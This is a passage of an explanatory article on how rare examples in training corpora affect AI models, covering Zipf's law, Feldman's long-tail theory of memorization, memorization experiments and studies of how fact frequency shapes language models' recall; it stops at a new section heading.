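# How rare training examples shape what AI models can do

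## What is the long tail of a training corpus?

A training corpus is the text, code, images or other material from which an AI model learns. Large language models, which produce text by predicting what comes next, learn mostly from web pages, and their corpora can contain trillions of words. Such a corpus covers a small number of subjects heavily. Its long tail is the huge number of facts, topics, languages and kinds of case that each appear rarely but together make up a large share of the whole. The name comes from the graph produced by ranking items from most common to rarest and plotting how often each occurs. The curve falls steeply, then continues for a long way just above zero.

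Researchers do not agree on a precise definition of the long tail. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) divides it into languages and dialects with little text, cultures with a small presence online, specialist fields, and knowledge that is too new or too old for the web to cover well. The survey treats low frequency as necessary but not sufficient for material to belong to the long tail.

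### How a model learns from its corpus

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. In this stage, OpenAI trained its model GPT-2 only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, according to *Better language models and their implications* (2019). More precisely, the model predicts tokens, the units that software splits text into before the model processes it. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name may take several. At every position in the text, the model assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. Training then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues), the paper that introduced GPT-2, reports a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and, for the largest version,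 1.5 billion parameters.

Training lowers a score called the loss. The loss for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. It is 0 if the model was certain, about 0.7 if the probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Developers average the loss over all tokens, so every subject counts in proportion to the amount of text about it. If a subject fills one token in a million, a model could go from excellent to very poor on it and the average would rise by only a few millionths. A good overall loss is therefore weak evidence of how well a model performs on the tail.

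Scaling means increasing the size of the model, the corpus and the computing power used in training. Loss falls fairly predictably as these grow, but Badhe and colleagues report that the gains concentrate on frequent facts and patterns. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter round of training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions or refuse certain requests. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that fine-tuning mostly brings out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. If they are right, the pretraining corpus determines much of what a finished model can do, including things its developers would prefer it couldn't do.

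### Zipf's law, with 50,000 items

Word counts follow a pattern called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. The frequency of the i-th most common word is proportional to 1/i, so the second most common word occurs half as often as the first, and the tenth occurs a tenth as often. In the Brown Corpus, an early collection of about a million words of American English, "the" occurs 69,971 times and "of", in second place, occurs 36,411 times.

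Suppose a corpus consists of 50,000 draws from a list of 50,000 items whose frequencies follow the law exactly. The probabilities must sum to one, so we divide each 1/i by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/50,000, which is about 11.4. The item of rank i then has probability 1/(11.4 × i), and its expected count in 50,000 draws is about 4,387/i.

| Rank of item | Expected appearances in 50,000 draws |
|---|---|
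| 1 | 4,387 |
| 10 | 439 |
| 100 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.44 |
| 50,000 | 0.09 |

The 100 most common items account for about 46% of all draws. The 45,613 items past rank 4,387, which make up 91% of the list, each have an expected count below one, but together they account for about 21% of the draws. A developer who ignored these items because each one looks negligible would therefore ignore about a fifth of the corpus. In a typical run, about 8,500 items are drawn exactly once and about 37,000 are never drawn.

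Real corpora don't follow the formula exactly, but they have the same general shape. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) counted the hyperlinks to each entity (a person, place or other named thing) in English Wikipedia. About 993,000 entities had a single link, 2.2 million had two to ten, and only 13,000 had more than a thousand. About three quarters of the linked entities had ten links or fewer. The steepness of the curve varies with the language. *PashtoCorp* (2026), a collection of 1.25 billion words of Pashto, fits a version of the law with 1/i^1.62 in place of 1/i. The exponent for English is usually 1.0 to 1.2. The paper attributes the difference to Pashto grammar, whose many word endings produce many rare forms.

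Whether an item is rare also depends on what it is compared with. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) counted mentions of 215 countries and territories in the corpus of the open model OLMo-2, adding up the variant names of each. China had 441 million mentions and Luxembourg had 6.8 million. Luxembourg is in the tail among countries, but very few people or villages will ever be mentioned that often.

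Enlarging a corpus doesn't eliminate its long tail, because the added text contains new word sequences. A big enough corpus would have no tail in the example above, where the list of items is fixed. *SoftMatcha 2* (Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard estimate that the number of distinct word sequences grows roughly as the corpus size raised to the power 1/1.5, so a corpus ten times as large holds about 4.6 times as many. Switching to another corpus also seems to help little. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) ranked trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in each of five separately collected corpora, and the rankings correlated at 0.87 to 0.97. Topics that are rare in one corpus are mostly rare in the others, presumably because people write little about them anywhere.

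### Four things that can be rare

A fact is rare when few documents state it. Dante's birthplace appears in many documents, while the birthplace of a minor poet of the same century may appear in only one. Most research on the tail concerns facts because they can be tested with short-answer questions, which are easy to grade.

A whole type of document or field of knowledge can be rare, and here the makers of a corpus have a large say. According to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), the commonest website in C4, a cleaned web corpus, supplies less than 0.05% of it, while the scientific repository arxiv.org accounts for more than 12% of the documents in RedPajama, another large corpus. *Organize the Web* (2025) labelled a corpus of 200 billion tokens by topic and by format so that developers can see such proportions and change them. How much a rare type of document matters depends on what one measures.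 When the makers of *PashtoCorp* took out its 16,867 PDF books, under 1% of the documents, the corpus lost 35% of its distinct words. Its coverage of a standard set of names stayed at 99.5%. (Some of the lost "words" may be scanning errors, which a vocabulary count treats as new words.)

A common class can also contain rare subtypes. Web text includes many reasoning questions, but few are in African American Vernacular English. Badhe and colleagues cite tests in which models often fail on questions in that dialect that they reliably solve in standard English. The long-tail theory of memorization starts from such subtypes, and holds that a learner may have to memorize single examples because nothing else in its data represents their subtype.

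Finally, an ordinary document can contain a short, rare passage. Radford and colleagues found short passages of French throughout the English pages in GPT-2's corpus. For example, one page quotes a man who dislikes the word "perfume" and prefers "parfum". Sorting the corpus page by page would label that page "English" and miss the French. Rathi and Radford take this as a reason to filter a corpus token by token, which keeps the harmless text around an unwanted passage.

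### Three claims inside "disproportionate"

People often say that rare data has a disproportionate effect on a model. The phrase covers at least three claims:

1. A single rare example has a large effect on some output of the model.
2. The tail as a whole carries much of the model's performance.
3. A small absolute number of examples is enough to produce a fact, skill or behaviour, whatever the size of the corpus.

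None of these claims implies the others. A single web page on a minor poet might determine whether a model can name the poet's birthplace but have no other noticeable effect, so one example would have a large effect on a tiny part of the model's behaviour. The claim about the whole tail can be true even if no single example has a large effect. In the 50,000-item corpus, a learner that knew nothing about the items past rank 4,387 could fail on up to 21% of new draws, though each of those items accounts for less than one draw in 50,000.

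If the claim about absolute numbers is true, the number of documents a model needs to learn a skill stays the same as the corpus grows. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 documents are enough. They would be one in 5,000 documents in a corpus of a million and one in five million in a corpus of a billion, but they would be enough in both. If the share of the data mattered instead, the model would need 200,000 of them in the larger corpus.

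Each question about rare examples needs a different test. To measure the effect of one example, a researcher compares models trained with and without it, or estimates the difference, since retraining takes a lot of compute. Measuring the combined effect of the tail requires removing rare examples in bulk. To find out whether a fixed number of examples is enough, a researcher has to hold that number constant across corpora of different sizes.

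### Counting the support for a fact

All of this requires a way to measure how often something appears in the corpus. The most direct method is to count a sequence of words. *Infini-gram* (2024) does this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that begins there. All occurrences of a phrase are adjacent in the list, so the program only has to find the first and last to count them. The system covers 5 trillion tokens, and a count on RedPajama takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) shrinks the index to 7% of the size of a standard suffix array, which makes exact search feasible for petabytes of text.

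An exact search counts only one wording, but the same fact can be written in many ways. Capital letters and even a leading space change the count, so *Counting Clues* (2025) combined four written forms of each medical diagnosis to measure its frequency. In a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, Yoneda and colleagues found "olympics gold medalist" 838 times and "olympic gold medalist" 95,816 times. Searching for only the first phrase would understate the number of mentions more than a hundredfold. Their search tool also matches words with similar meanings, but it cannot match "U.S." to "United States".

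The damage is not always that large. When the same group searched the corpus for questions from standard tests, exact search flagged 338 of 2,564. The looser search added 36, and inspection confirmed 29 of those. But even the looser search would miss questions that had been thoroughly reworded.

For facts, counting entities works better than counting strings. Kandpal and colleagues ran an entity linker, a program that decides which person or place a name refers to, over 2.1 terabytes of text. For the question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. They then checked 300 documents by hand, each for a different question. A third contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant, so roughly 40% of the documents the method counts are irrelevant. The method is also least reliable for rare facts. They discarded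 questions with a count of zero because they thought the linker had probably made a mistake. Simpler counts of only the question's entity or only the answer's stopped tracking the models' accuracy when the two entities appeared together fewer than five times.

Gottesman and colleagues annotated Wikipedia so that "Buffalo", "the Bills" and "the team" all count as mentions of the Buffalo Bills when the context calls for it, and "Buffalo" counts as a mention of the city elsewhere. At least 97% of the passages their index returned were about the right entity. When the search instead used every known alias, the usual way to catch more mentions, the figure fell as low as 27%. Annotating 3.6 billion tokens, well under a thousandth of what Infini-gram covers, took five days on eight high-end processors, so the most trustworthy counts come from the smallest corpora.

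Text that is relevant to a fact or skill without stating it directly is even harder to identify. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched the corpus of the open model Olmo 3 by meaning. Software turned each text into a list of numbers and used these to find the corpus texts closest to each test question, and a language model then judged a sample of the matches. The search found many exact copies of logic puzzles from a set called ZebraLogic, a few rewordings, and a large number of much easier puzzles of the same type. A search can't show whether the easy puzzles help a model solve the hard ones. Finding out requires training a model without the easy puzzles and testing it on the hard ones. For the same reason, a report that a model learned something from a single example usually means only that a search found one example, and other text may have helped.

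### Does removing the data remove the capability?

If a small part of the data gives a model an unwanted capability, developers can remove that part before training. GPT-2 is an early, accidental example. Its developers removed non-English pages from the corpus, and a language detector later found only 10 megabytes of French in the 40 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000. Yet the model could still translate a little. Radford and colleagues measured its translations using BLEU, which scores overlap with human translations from 0 to 100. GPT-2 scored 11.5 from French into English, compared with 33.5 for the best system of the time that learned without paired translations. It scored only 5 from English into French, slightly worse than swapping words one by one using an automatically built dictionary.

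Removing the French clearly did not eliminate the model's ability in the language. Measuring how much ability was lost would require a second model trained on the same pages with the French left in. Rathi and Radford made that kind of comparison for medicine, which they used as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They filtered medical text out of a corpus while trying to keep text on the neighbouring field of biology, and found that medical ability fell substantially.

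In other cases, the effect of filtering depends on which of the claims about rare data is true. If a model needs only a small, fixed number of examples, a filter that catches 99% of 100,000 relevant documents may still fail, because it leaves 1,000. If the capability draws on most of the material, the same filter would be almost entirely effective. If the model can piece the capability together from related text, even a perfect filter would fail, because it would not remove that text.

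## Why would a learner need its rare examples?

In the 50,000-item corpus above, a learner that knew nothing about the rarest items could fail on a fifth of new draws. But it shouldn't necessarily store every rare example, because some are errors or oddities that will never come up again. The traditional advice in machine learning is to ignore these. A model that fits every quirk of its training data tends to do worse on new data, which is called overfitting. Developers guard against it with regularization techniques, which push a model towards simple patterns shared by many examples.

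Modern image classifiers, which assign each picture a label such as "bee", don't fit this account well. They typically get 95 to 100% of their training pictures right, including mislabelled ones, but often only 50 to 80% of new pictures. In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman (2019) proposed an explanation known as the long-tail theory of memorization. According to this theory, when data has a long tail, a learner can't come close to the best possible accuracy on new data unless it memorizes, and it has to memorize worthless examples along with useful ones.

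### Feldman's argument

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, contains many species, which people photograph close up, in foliage or against the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, and they need not match any category a person would name. The learner doesn't know their frequencies in advance. Feldman also assumes that the learner can't predict well on a subpopulation until it has seen at least one example from it.

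In a training set of n pictures, some subpopulations will appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of about 1/n, it will come up about once in every n new pictures, so learning its label from the single example lowers the error on new data by about 1/n. If the subpopulation is far rarer than that, fitting the example gains almost nothing. A single example looks the same in both cases, so the learner has to fit every such example to be sure of fitting the useful ones.

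Feldman gives an extreme case. Half of all draws come from n/2 items, each with a frequency of 1/n, and the other half come from a vast number of items with a frequency of 1/n². Of the items that appear exactly once in a sample of n draws, about 27% belong to the first group, which is the useful one to learn. A learner given the frequencies could ignore the other 73% and lose almost no accuracy. Without the frequencies, a learner that fits only half of its data has an error more than 13 percentage points above the best possible.

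The same reasoning covers some mislabelled examples. If a picture of a common breed of dog is labelled "cat", hundreds of similar pictures reveal the mistake, and fitting the wrong label is unnecessary and perhaps harmful. If a picture has no similar pictures in the training set, its label may still be wrong, but it is the learner's best guess as long as it is more likely to be right than any other label. The learner loses less by not fitting the label as it becomes less trustworthy.

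### The cost of leaving single examples unfitted

Feldman proved a lower bound on what a learner loses:

error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of examples that occur once and that the model gets wrong)

"Best possible" means the lowest error that any algorithm could reach with the same data. The quantity τ₁ (tau-one) is the average true frequency of an item, given that it turned up exactly once in n draws:

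τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of an item picked at random from the list, and E is the average over such picks. An item turns up exactly once with probability nα(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹, so the formula averages the frequencies after weighting each item by its chance of appearing once. (The extra n cancels.)

For the Zipf corpus of 50,000 draws from 50,000 items, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, so the true frequency of an item that appeared once is, on average, a little under half its observed frequency of 1/n. About 17% of the draws are such items. With ten equally common classes, a learner that guesses on these items gets nine in ten of them wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points, to its error. The best possible error is about 15%, because no learner can do better than guess on items it has never seen. With two classes, guessing on the items that appeared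 once adds 4 points to a best possible error of 8.5%.

The benefit of fitting varies widely across items. By the same arithmetic, items ranked in about the top 8,800 make up about 29% of those that appear once but account for about two thirds of the benefit. Fitting the rarest item on the list adds only 0.09/n. With access to the ranks, the learner would do almost as well with much less memorization.

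Many one-off examples alone don't make memorization worthwhile. Feldman also proved that ignoring them adds almost no error if nothing in the data has a frequency near 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. A corpus full of random serial numbers would contain a huge number of items that occur once, but a learner could ignore them all without becoming less accurate. The theory applies only when frequencies decline gradually, so that many items fall near 1/n, the borderline between useful and worthless to memorize.

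The theorem also requires labels that a learner can't work out from the rest of the data. If the unusual bird shares enough with other birds, a good model will label it correctly without having seen one like it. The theorem can't establish how often this happens in real data, so that has to be measured.

### Measuring memorization

Getting a training example right is not the same as memorizing it. A network that has seen 500 maple trees will probably recognize one of them even if that particular picture was missing from its training set. Feldman therefore defined a memorization score, which compares training with and without example i:

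mem(i) = P(correct on i, trained with i) − P(correct on i, trained without i)

The probabilities account for randomness in training, such as the random starting values of the parameters. If networks trained with a picture get it right 95% of the time, and networks trained without it get it right 15% of the time, the score is 0.8. Influence is the same difference measured on another example, usually from the test set, which developers keep out of training to check how well the model generalizes. A training picture has an influence of 0.2 on a test picture if including it in training raises the chance of getting the test picture right by 20 percentage points.

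Measuring these scores directly would mean leaving out each example in turn and retraining many times, which comes to millions of runs for a set of 50,000. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated them with far fewer runs. They trained each network on a random 70% of the data, so each picture was in most of the training sets but not all. For each picture, they compared the networks that had trained on it with those that hadn't, so the same runs gave estimates for every picture. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. For CIFAR-100, with 50,000 small pictures in 100 classes, and for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they used 4,000.

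About 32% of the ImageNet pictures had scores of at least 0.3. The pictures with scores near 1 were a mixture of unusual views, ambiguous images and labelling errors, as the theory predicts. Retraining without that 32% lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while retraining without an equally large random set lowered it by 2.6.

The 0.8-point difference is modest, but it probably understates the value of the useful rare pictures, because the memorized set also contains mislabelled pictures that the network is better off without, and because a random third of the data includes a third of the memorized pictures. Still, the network kept nearly all of its accuracy without the third of its training set that was hardest to predict from the rest, so most of its ability evidently came from more common examples. The experiment also tests whether the pictures are useful, not whether the network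 has to memorize them. Removing a picture takes away everything the network could have learned from it, including features it shares with other pictures.

Feldman and Zhang got clearer results when they searched for individual pairs. Each pair consisted of a memorized training picture (with a score of at least 0.25) and a test picture of the same class on which it had an influence of at least 0.15.

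| Dataset | Pairs found | Test pictures affected | Affected by only one training picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 35 | 33 (0.33% of test set) | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 (8.88%) | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 (2.92%) | 1,298 |

Nearly nine in ten of the affected ImageNet pictures depended on a single training picture, which usually looked very much like them. This is good evidence that one rare example can strongly affect some output, but much weaker evidence that a model's performance depends on the tail as a whole. Adding up the minimum influence of 0.15 over all 1,641 pairs gives about half a percentage point of ImageNet accuracy. The true total must be higher, since many influences exceed the minimum and the search ignored weaker ones, but a figure like Feldman's 7 points can't be derived from this table.

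Feldman and Zhang retrained on CIFAR-100 without the memorized pictures in these pairs, which made up at most 1,015 of the 50,000 training pictures. Accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 affected test pictures it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. A drop on those pictures was expected, because the researchers had selected the pairs for their influence. The small change elsewhere is more informative. The removed pictures each helped with one or two closely related test pictures and did almost nothing for the rest.

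### Text classification and near-duplicate pictures

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal test on three language tasks. They fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, to judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and which topic a question belongs to. Each task had about 7,000 to 10,000 training examples. On the film reviews, removing the 30% of training examples with the highest memorization scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30% lowered it by 0.70. The other two tasks showed the same pattern.

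Some of the highly memorized examples were obviously rare. One depended on treating "keyboard" and "piano" as equivalent, a pairing that occurs only twice in the training data. Others were mixed reviews. In the most memorized tenth of the negative reviews, 36% of the phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative reviews overall. A review that praises the premise before condemning the film is hard to classify but isn't obviously rare, so the memorization scores may partly reflect difficulty rather than rarity.

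The way Zheng and Jiang obtained the scores is also a problem. They used influence functions, which estimate the effect of removing an example by analyzing a single trained model, without retraining it. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023) warn in *SoK*, a review of research on memorization, that such estimates correlate poorly with the results of real retraining, and apparently even more poorly in larger and deeper networks. The accuracy losses don't have this problem, because Zheng and Jiang measured them by retraining the model five times for each comparison. They show that the examples picked out by the scores matter more than random ones, whatever the scores measure.

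For pictures, part of the effect comes from test pictures that closely match a training picture. Feldman and Zhang noticed that influences above 0.4 nearly always came from near-duplicates or from photographs taken in the same session. Barz and Denzler (2019), in *Do We Train on Test Data?*, found that 891 of the 10,000 test pictures in CIFAR-100 had a duplicate in the training set, usually an inexact one. Their network got 2.9% of those pictures wrong, compared with 26.1% of the whole test set. Without them, the error would be about 28.4%, so duplicates may raise the measured accuracy by about two points. The effect is smaller on CIFAR-10, a similar set with only ten classes. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) counted about 800 near-duplicates there, using a broader definition, and estimated that they raise accuracy by 0.6 points.

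Near-duplicate pictures make CIFAR-100 a favorable test of the theory. A pair of them fits Feldman's description of a rare subpopulation, but it exists because of how somebody collected the pictures, and a classifier in everyday use would not keep receiving photographs from the same session. Duplicates can't explain all of the results, since more than 80% of the influences that Feldman and Zhang found were below 0.4, and most of those pairs were similar pictures from different sources.

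### Can a network do without memorizing?

Some researchers doubted that memorization matters before the theory was proposed. Krueger and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Nets Don't Learn via Memorization*, showed that well-tuned regularization can make a network worse at fitting random noise without harming its accuracy on real data. Feldman replied to a longer paper with the same finding that nearly all of its regularized networks still fitted their real training data almost perfectly while scoring at most 78% on new data, so they were still memorizing a great deal. With the only two techniques that prevented a perfect fit, test accuracy fell along with the ability to fit noise.

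A proper test would keep all the examples in the training set but stop the network from memorizing them. Differential privacy comes close. It mathematically guarantees that no single training example can change the resulting model much, which rules out high memorization scores. Feldman cites an earlier experiment in which private training reached 98% on MNIST and 82.7% on pictures of house numbers, while ordinary training of the same models reached 99.2% and 92.8%. But private training usually works by adding noise, which can lower accuracy in ways unrelated to memorization.

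Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) used a more targeted method in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They gave every training picture an extra, random label and added a second output to the network that had to predict this label from the network's internal representation of the picture. A random label is unrelated to the picture's content, so the second output can succeed only if the representation identifies individual pictures. On ImageNet, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The researchers then penalized the main network for representations from which the second output could predict the random labels.

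The penalty raised test accuracy on the full ImageNet by 1.5 points to 68.5%, but it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 and brought no improvement on a set of questions from Yahoo! Answers. The benefit seems to depend on the amount of data. It disappeared when Becker and colleagues trained on small fractions of ImageNet. When they used a version of ImageNet in which many classes have few training pictures, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80. The results with scarce examples fit Feldman's view. With plentiful examples, the network in this experiment memorized more than helped its accuracy. That doesn't contradict the theorem, which compares a learner with the best possible one and doesn't imply that a given network improves the more it memorizes.

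In the ImageNet experiment, the penalty applied only to the last of twelve layers, and memorization increased in several of the earlier ones. When the researchers penalized all twelve layers, accuracy no longer improved. On CIFAR-100, the near-duplicates caused part of the harm, which was smaller on a test set without them.

Becker and colleagues also question whether Feldman's score measures memorization. On CIFAR-100 it had almost no correlation (0.08) with their own measure. Suppose a training set contains two nearly identical pictures of an unusual bee. A network can store both, yet each will have a low score, because a network trained on only one still classifies the other correctly. The score measures how far an example is from anything else in the data. That is arguably more useful for studying rare examples, but a low score doesn't prove that a network hasn't stored an example.

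Memorization can also do harm. *The Pitfalls of Memorization* (Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that learn a simple but misleading rule and memorize the exceptions. For example, a network might recognize cows by the grass behind them and memorize the few training pictures of cows on beaches. Its training loss then reaches zero, so training no longer pushes it to learn what a cow looks like. The rare beach pictures could have corrected the rule if the network hadn't memorized them.

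Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) object in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* that research on the subject groups valid but unusual examples with plain errors, although their effects differ. Feldman would answer that a learner can't tell them apart when it has seen only one of each. That is true in his model, where the learner has only the training set. A developer can often find out more by asking a person to check the label or by looking for similar examples in another dataset. Developers could therefore avoid much of the useless memorization in principle, but this would take extra work on the examples that are most numerous and least alike.

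### New combinations of memorized parts

In Feldman's account, a memorized example helps only when something from the same subpopulation comes up again. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that a model that has memorized two rare things separately may also be able to handle a case that combines them, even though no training example did.

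Their theory concerns a linear model, which adds up a fixed weight for every feature present, as a shop adds up the prices of the items in a basket. Suppose each receipt lists the items but shows only the total price. Thousands of receipts for bread, milk and eggs are enough to determine the price of each. If one receipt also includes saffron, subtracting the known prices gives the price of saffron, and another receipt could give the price of truffles in the same way. The total for a basket with both is then predictable, even if nobody has ever bought them together. But if saffron and truffles appear only once, on the same receipt, subtraction gives only their combined price. Zhou and colleagues proved that when frequencies fall off steeply enough, most rare features in the data occur without another rare feature, so the model can learn their weights. If the training totals contain random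 errors, the error on a new combination grows with the number of rare features in it.

They then tried small neural networks. Each input consisted of three pictures, mostly handwritten digits, and the network had to predict the sum of their values. The researchers added ten characters from another collection, gave each a value from 0 to 9, and included each in exactly one training example. Every test example contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training. The researchers trained some networks without restriction, and these memorized the data. They trained others with strong weight decay, a form of regularization that keeps parameters small.

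| How the network combines the three pictures | Test loss, memorizing | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Processes each separately, adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Processes each separately, one trained layer combines them | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Processes each separately, two trained layers combine them | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Processes all three together from the start | 22.97 | 23.65 |

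Memorization helped a lot in the first three designs but hardly at all in the last, whose training loss was just as close to zero. So besides memorizing the parts, the network needs a structure that keeps them separate, which Zhou and colleagues built in by hand. The test also reused the same pictures of the rare characters, so the networks had to recombine what they had stored but didn't have to recognize new drawings of it. Strong weight decay may have harmed the networks in other ways too, though their training loss rose only slightly.

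The result shows that rare examples can help more than Feldman's calculation allows, since one memorized part may be useful in many combinations. It does not show whether large language models benefit in this way. Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusions to the linear theory and to small networks trained on labelled data. They also note that memorized parts can mislead a model if they are mislabelled or happen to coincide with something irrelevant.

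### Models that read most text once

Nearly all of this evidence comes from classifiers, which usually train on each example many times. Becker and colleagues made 90 passes over ImageNet, so their network processed even a one-of-a-kind picture 90 times. For CIFAR-100 they made 200 passes. Developers of large language models typically pass over most of their corpus only once or a few times, so a fact that appears on one web page may lead to a single small adjustment of the parameters, which may not be enough to fit it.

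Language models also differ from image classifiers in their average memorization score. Feldman showed that this average, taken over a dataset, is expected to equal the gap between accuracy on the training data and accuracy on new data. A classifier that gets every training picture right and 76% of new ones has an average score of about 0.24. A language model that has read its corpus once usually predicts new text of the same kind about as well as the text it trained on, so its average score must be close to zero. A few examples could still be heavily memorized, since an average of 0.01 could mean that one example in a hundred has a score of 1. But memorization can't be as widespread as it was in CIFAR-100, where Feldman and Zhang found that 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures had scores above 0.25.

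Language models also differ from classifiers in what they have to memorize. A classifier has to store one label per picture, while a language model has to predict every token of a page, and most of those tokens follow from grammar and common knowledge. Researchers can still apply the score to text by measuring the accuracy of the predicted words instead of the accuracy of a label. *Memorization in deep learning* (2024), a survey, calls this counterfactual memorization. *Trade-offs in Data Memorization* (2025), a theoretical paper, also looks beyond labels. It describes artificial problems in which a learner with only one relevant example has to store an amount of information proportional to the example's full length, even though most of it is irrelevant to the task.

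Feldman's central argument partly carries over to text. It requires items with a frequency of about 1/n, and a web corpus of any size has them, because new pages keep adding rare items. A language model that fails to learn facts stated once or twice will therefore be somewhat less accurate than a better learner could be. However, Feldman's ideal learner fits an example as soon as it appears and has unlimited storage. His theorem gives the accuracy lost when a rare fact goes unlearned, but it doesn't cover how many times a real network must be trained on the fact before it can recall it.

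## Does a model know a fact better the more often it appears?

In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues measured how a language model's accuracy on a fact, when answering from memory, depends on the number of documents that support it. They counted the documents that mention both the question's entity and the answer's, then compared these counts with the accuracy of GPT-Neo models (125 million to 20 billion parameters) and BLOOM models (560 million to 176 billion), two open families whose training corpora are public.

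Accuracy rose steadily with the number of relevant training documents. The largest BLOOM model correctly answered about 25% of trivia questions with around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000, so each tenfold increase added roughly ten percentage points. Accuracy also rose with model size. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest.

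Kandpal and colleagues checked whether questions about rare facts are simply harder, using human accuracy on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries that several people had answered with the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents. The researchers suspect this is because questions about obscure subjects tend to be simple and the Wikipedia pages are shorter. Because people were reading rather than remembering, the result isn't evidence about human memory, but it does show that the rare questions weren't confusing or badly posed.

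### Retraining without the relevant documents

Correlation doesn't establish that more relevant documents caused higher accuracy, so Kandpal and colleagues also ran a removal experiment. They trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on one pass over the web corpus C4. They then sampled 100 trivia questions from each range of document counts (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), deleted every document relevant to those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. This removed about 30% of C4, because the entities in the questions with the most relevant documents appear together on a huge number of pages.

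The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had only a few, the two models scored about the same, because the first model could hardly answer them even with those documents.

A model that learns more from a handful of documents would lose more when they are removed, so the experiment doesn't show that rare documents are useless in general. The experiment is also flawed because the second model trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. Kandpal and colleagues tried to deal with this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but the shorter training could still have caused some of the drop on those questions. The shorter training is unlikely to explain why the drop was so much larger for well-supported facts.

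### The quadrillion-parameter forecast

Kandpal and colleagues also estimated how large a model would have to be to answer questions about rare facts. On questions from the Natural Questions dataset with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose almost linearly with the logarithm of their size. If this trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ (one quintillion) parameters to match human accuracy. The paper's introduction gives 10¹⁵ (one quadrillion) as an example. A model of either size would be far larger than any company could train.

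The forecast varied only model size. It held the corpus and training method fixed, and the models had to answer without working through the question first. Developers have since changed all three.

Newer tests use different questions, so they can't show exactly how far off the forecast was. They also rarely count documents, because most companies don't publish their training data. Instead they measure popularity, for example by visits to the Wikipedia page where a fact appears.

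The most informative of these tests separates facts a model has stored from facts it can recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the part of the original passage that comes before it, typically about 100 words. It counts the fact as known only if the model can also answer four ordinary questions about it without the passage. Two questions follow the order of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reverse it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?"). For each question, more than half of the model's gradable answers must be right.

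The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. Without reasoning first, they still failed to recall between a quarter and a third. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show where popularity matters:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Most-visited fifth of pages | Least-visited fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without reasoning | 84.6% | 63.3% |
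| Encoded facts recalled with reasoning | 95.9% | 83.4% |

If we multiply the rates in the last column, we find that Gemini 3 Pro knew about 60% of the rare facts without reasoning and about 79% with it. That is far better than the forecast suggests for any existing model. The 95 to 98% may be slightly too high, since a strong model could sometimes guess the answer from the preceding passage. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts but relied largely on another model to identify them.

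Wikipedia also covers relatively prominent facts, and other sites repeat much of its content. The facts on a page in the least-visited fifth may therefore appear far more often in a corpus than those needed to answer Kandpal and colleagues' most obscure questions.

### Tests with worse results

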